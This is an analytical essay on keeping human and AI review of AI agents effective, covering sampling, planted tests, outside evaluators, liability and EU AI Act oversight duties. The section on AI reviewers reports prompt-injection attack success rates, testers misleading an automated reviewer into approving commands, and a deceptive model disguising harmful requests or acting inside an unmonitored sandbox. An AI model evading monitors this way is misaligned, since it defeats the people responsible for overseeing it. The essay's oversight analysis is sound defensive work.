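A company that uses agents could publish more useful figures than headcount, including how many cases needed human review, how many received it, how long reviewers spent on each and how often they refused approval. Its software probably records most of this already, so the direct cost is low. The company may object that competitors would learn how much work its agents do. Attackers could also learn when reviewers are overloaded, although publishing only quarterly figures would make that harder.

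Reporting averages would be the easiest way to make such figures look better than they are. A company could report an average of three minutes per case when half the cases got ten seconds and the other half nearly six minutes. Publishing the share of cases that got less than 30 seconds would expose this.

### Random samples and planted errors

Even honest capacity figures can't show whether reviewers notice faults. One way to find out how many faults get through is to check a random sample of finished actions. If one action in 1,000 is faulty, the chance that a sample of 3,000 contains at least one faulty action is

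1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

At three minutes each, the sample takes 150 hours, which is a month's work for one and a half reviewers. The size of the sample doesn't depend on how many actions the agents take, so reviewing it would take just as long after the eightfold growth. Sampling is therefore much easier to keep up than reviewing a fixed share of actions.

The 95% chance holds only if reviewers recognise every fault they see. If they catch only 39%, as programmers did with hidden errors in the coding experiment, the chance of finding one falls to 69%, and reviewers would have to check about 7,700 actions to bring it back to 95%. A sample of 3,000 has only a 3% chance of including a fault that occurs once in 100,000 actions. Sampling also comes too late to prevent harm, and it misses most faults. At one fault per 1,000 actions, the agents in the example take 200 faulty actions a day, and a sample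 of 3,000 would contain about three of them.

Planted test cases, which some moderation teams already use, measure how well reviewers catch faults. With agents, the company also has to make sure that the planted actions can't run. Reid and colleagues also suggest using real past cases. People with plenty of time first work out the right answers, and the company then compares these with what reviewers catch under their normal workload. The difference is a rough estimate of how many faults reviewers miss because of their workload.

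One hundred planted cases a month would take five hours to review. If reviewers caught 80 of them, their true detection rate would probably be between 71% and 87%. The tests also give reviewers practice at spotting errors they rarely see. Managers judged on the results have a reason to make the planted errors easy or recognisable, so someone else should write them.

A planted test can also provide evidence against human review, as Anthropic's did. A company that wants to keep its reviewers should plan to act on poor results, for example by giving them fewer cases, and then test again.

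### Outside reviewers

People from outside the company could write the planted tests and check the samples. The 2026 proposals for AI developers would go further and place evaluators inside the company. Anthropic has given broad access to one organisation, METR, while OpenAI has divided the work among four assessors, each with an agreed scope.

Each of these designs could weaken over time. OpenAI could let its agreement with the harshest assessor lapse and still say that it has three others. Anthropic would find it harder to drop METR quietly, but if it did, it would lose most of this kind of scrutiny at once. Narrow scopes can also leave gaps, because a problem that begins in training and appears only when staff use the model might not fall within any one assessor's scope.

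Neither company lets evaluators stop a release, whereas the Federal Aviation Administration could limit Boeing's production after the door plug accident. An evaluator who reported to a regulator with similar powers would be harder to ignore. The evaluators' pay would be a small expense for a large developer. Delays and the risk that secrets leak would be bigger drawbacks.

Thousands of ordinary companies also use agents, and evaluators can't work on site at all of them. A yearly audit of the review system is more realistic for those companies. Like any other audit, it could become ineffective if the company chooses the auditor and knows in advance which week the auditor will examine.

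### Liability and insurance

The safeguards described so far all cost money, and a company has more reason to pay for them if it bears the losses when review fails. The revised EU product liability directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, should make companies bear more of those losses. According to Bauer, the directive creates duties to disclose evidence. In some cases, such as when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, courts can also presume that a product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, though the company can try to rebut the presumption.

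In the earlier example, a company that bore half of any loss saved money by cutting reviewers who cost $6 million a year. If easier lawsuits raised its share to 70%, the reviewers would be worth $7 million a year to the company instead of $5 million, and it would keep them.

Insurers could base premiums on the results of planted tests, which would help them tell good review from bad. But the premiums might lead some small companies to give up useful agents.

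A company could also let its reviewers take the blame for failures they couldn't realistically have prevented. Fink, in a legal analysis cited in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, calls such a person a "liability sponge", and the term would fit a reviewer who has 22.5 seconds per case.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act has a general duty of human oversight only for systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants. An agent that writes code for an online shop would usually fall outside that class. A company can't take a system out of the high-risk class by adding a human reviewer, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's summary of the draft guidelines on classification.

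The duty falls partly on the provider that develops the system. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse that output;
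- interrupt the system so that it comes to a safe stop.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. The deployer must also keep the system's logs for at least six months and suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk as the act defines it.

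Article 14 requires human oversight to be effective, and *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) argues that a person who merely rubber-stamps a system's output doesn't meet that standard. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that companies may not always be able to meet it with agents, because Article 14 assumes that people can follow an agent's behaviour in real time and that halting or reversing its actions is technically possible.

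The two articles set a minimum number of people in only one case. When a system identifies someone from a distance by their face or another physical trait, at least two people must separately confirm the match before the deployer acts on it, with exceptions for police and border control. Otherwise, Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own resources.

So the act doesn't settle whether 40 people may review 32,000 cases a day. A regulator could argue that the reviewers lack the necessary support. The company could reply that all 40 have training, authority and a stop button. The provider could prevent this dispute by setting a maximum load per reviewer in its instructions, which deployers have to follow. But a provider has little commercial reason to make its product more expensive to use.

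None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start for most high-risk systems in August 2026, but lawmakers amended the act that July to postpone them. The new dates in the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* are 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses listed in the act, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), cites the lateness of technical standards and national authorities as the cause. It also softens a duty to train staff. Companies no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI well enough, but they must still take measures to support that understanding.

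The missing standards could still add numbers. The Commission asked for them in 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service keeps up to date. The Commission also plans guidelines on the duties of providers and deployers, but these won't be binding.

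### Cheaper and better reviewers

Companies might not need most of these safeguards if AI could review agents better and more cheaply than people can, as it already does for some kinds of review.

OpenAI's Auto-review uses a second AI agent to approve or refuse actions Codex proposes. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within a restricted environment and needed no approval. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and asked a person about the other three.

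At that rate, the company with 200,000 daily actions would send a person 60 cases a day instead of 4,000, and reviewing them would take three hours. After eightfold growth, five reviewers could handle a workload that would otherwise need 320.

Automated review can also work well. Anthropic's classifier stopped far more of the planted dangerous commands than its human testers did. In OpenAI's tests, Auto-review refused 90.3% of invented cases in which an agent went too far, for example by weakening security or doing something irreversible.

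AI reviewers can also resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent will read. Anthropic hired Trajectory Labs to test this. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with no reviewer and 5.83% of the time with Auto-review. No attacks succeeded against the Claude models that ran with Anthropic's classifier. But only 0.09% of attacks had succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without it, so that result is very weak evidence of the classifier's effectiveness.

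Both companies were testing or promoting their own products. OpenAI is fairly open about the weaknesses of Auto-review, which its testers sometimes misled into approving commands. OpenAI also warns that Auto-review doesn't protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions. Such a model could make a harmful request look harmless, or do damage inside the restricted environment, which Auto-review doesn't monitor.

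AI reviewers did much worse when they had to decide whether work was correct. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), ten models each reviewed 2,180 pieces of AI-written code, half of which were wrong. The seven lenient models accepted 77–95% of the wrong code. The other three, including GPT-6 Astra, were stricter and rejected 41–58% of the correct code. No model scored above 0.15 on a scale where guessing scores 0 and perfect judgment scores 1.

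This is consistent with the results on dangerous commands, because a command that deletes a database looks risky in almost any project, while whether code is correct depends on what the customer wanted. More information might help. OpenAI found that a GPT-5 model reviewing code caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms when it could see the whole codebase and run programs.

A reviewer that shares the agent's mistakes is a harder problem. If an agent makes a serious mistake once in 1,000 actions and an independent reviewer misses 10% of those mistakes, one action in 10,000 goes seriously wrong unnoticed. But if both misread an instruction in the same way, the reviewer may miss nearly all the resulting mistakes. Reid and colleagues warn about such correlated errors, and *Flow-by-Flow* argues that an AI reviewer must itself be verified wherever a person is accountable for the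 result. People could verify the reviewer by checking random samples of what it approved.

### Decisions that need an answerable person

For agents, a sensible division of the work might be:

| Decision | Who should review it |
|---|---|
| Commands with familiar dangers, such as deleting files or exposing passwords | AI, while people check samples |
| Code that engineers can test and easily reverse | AI and automatic tests, while people check samples |
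| Large payments and risky changes to live systems | AI first, then a person |
| Rejecting a job applicant or reporting someone to the police | A person who can hear objections and change the decision |
| Giving an agent more access or changing the AI reviewer's rules | A person outside the team that uses the agent |

Reid and colleagues observe that nobody can punish an AI system or hold it accountable for what it does. That alone doesn't justify having a person approve every refund, because a customer can sue the company whether a person or an AI made the decision. The AI's lack of accountability matters more when someone loses a job or comes under suspicion. Money may not repair the harm, and the person harmed needs somebody with the authority to consider new facts and admit a mistake.

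AI may get better at listening to objections, and some people might prefer it to a hurried official. But the last row of the table would still need a person, because if AI reviewers could widen their own authority, the company would have no independent way to stop them.

These decisions should be rare enough for people to take their time. If they made up 0.05% of the 1.6 million daily actions in the example, there would be 800 a day, which would occupy 27 people at ten minutes each. The company's original 40 reviewers could then handle eightfold growth, and the other 13 could check a random sample of 3,000 actions in two and a half days. Those 13 would be the easiest to cut, because no agent or customer would be waiting for them.
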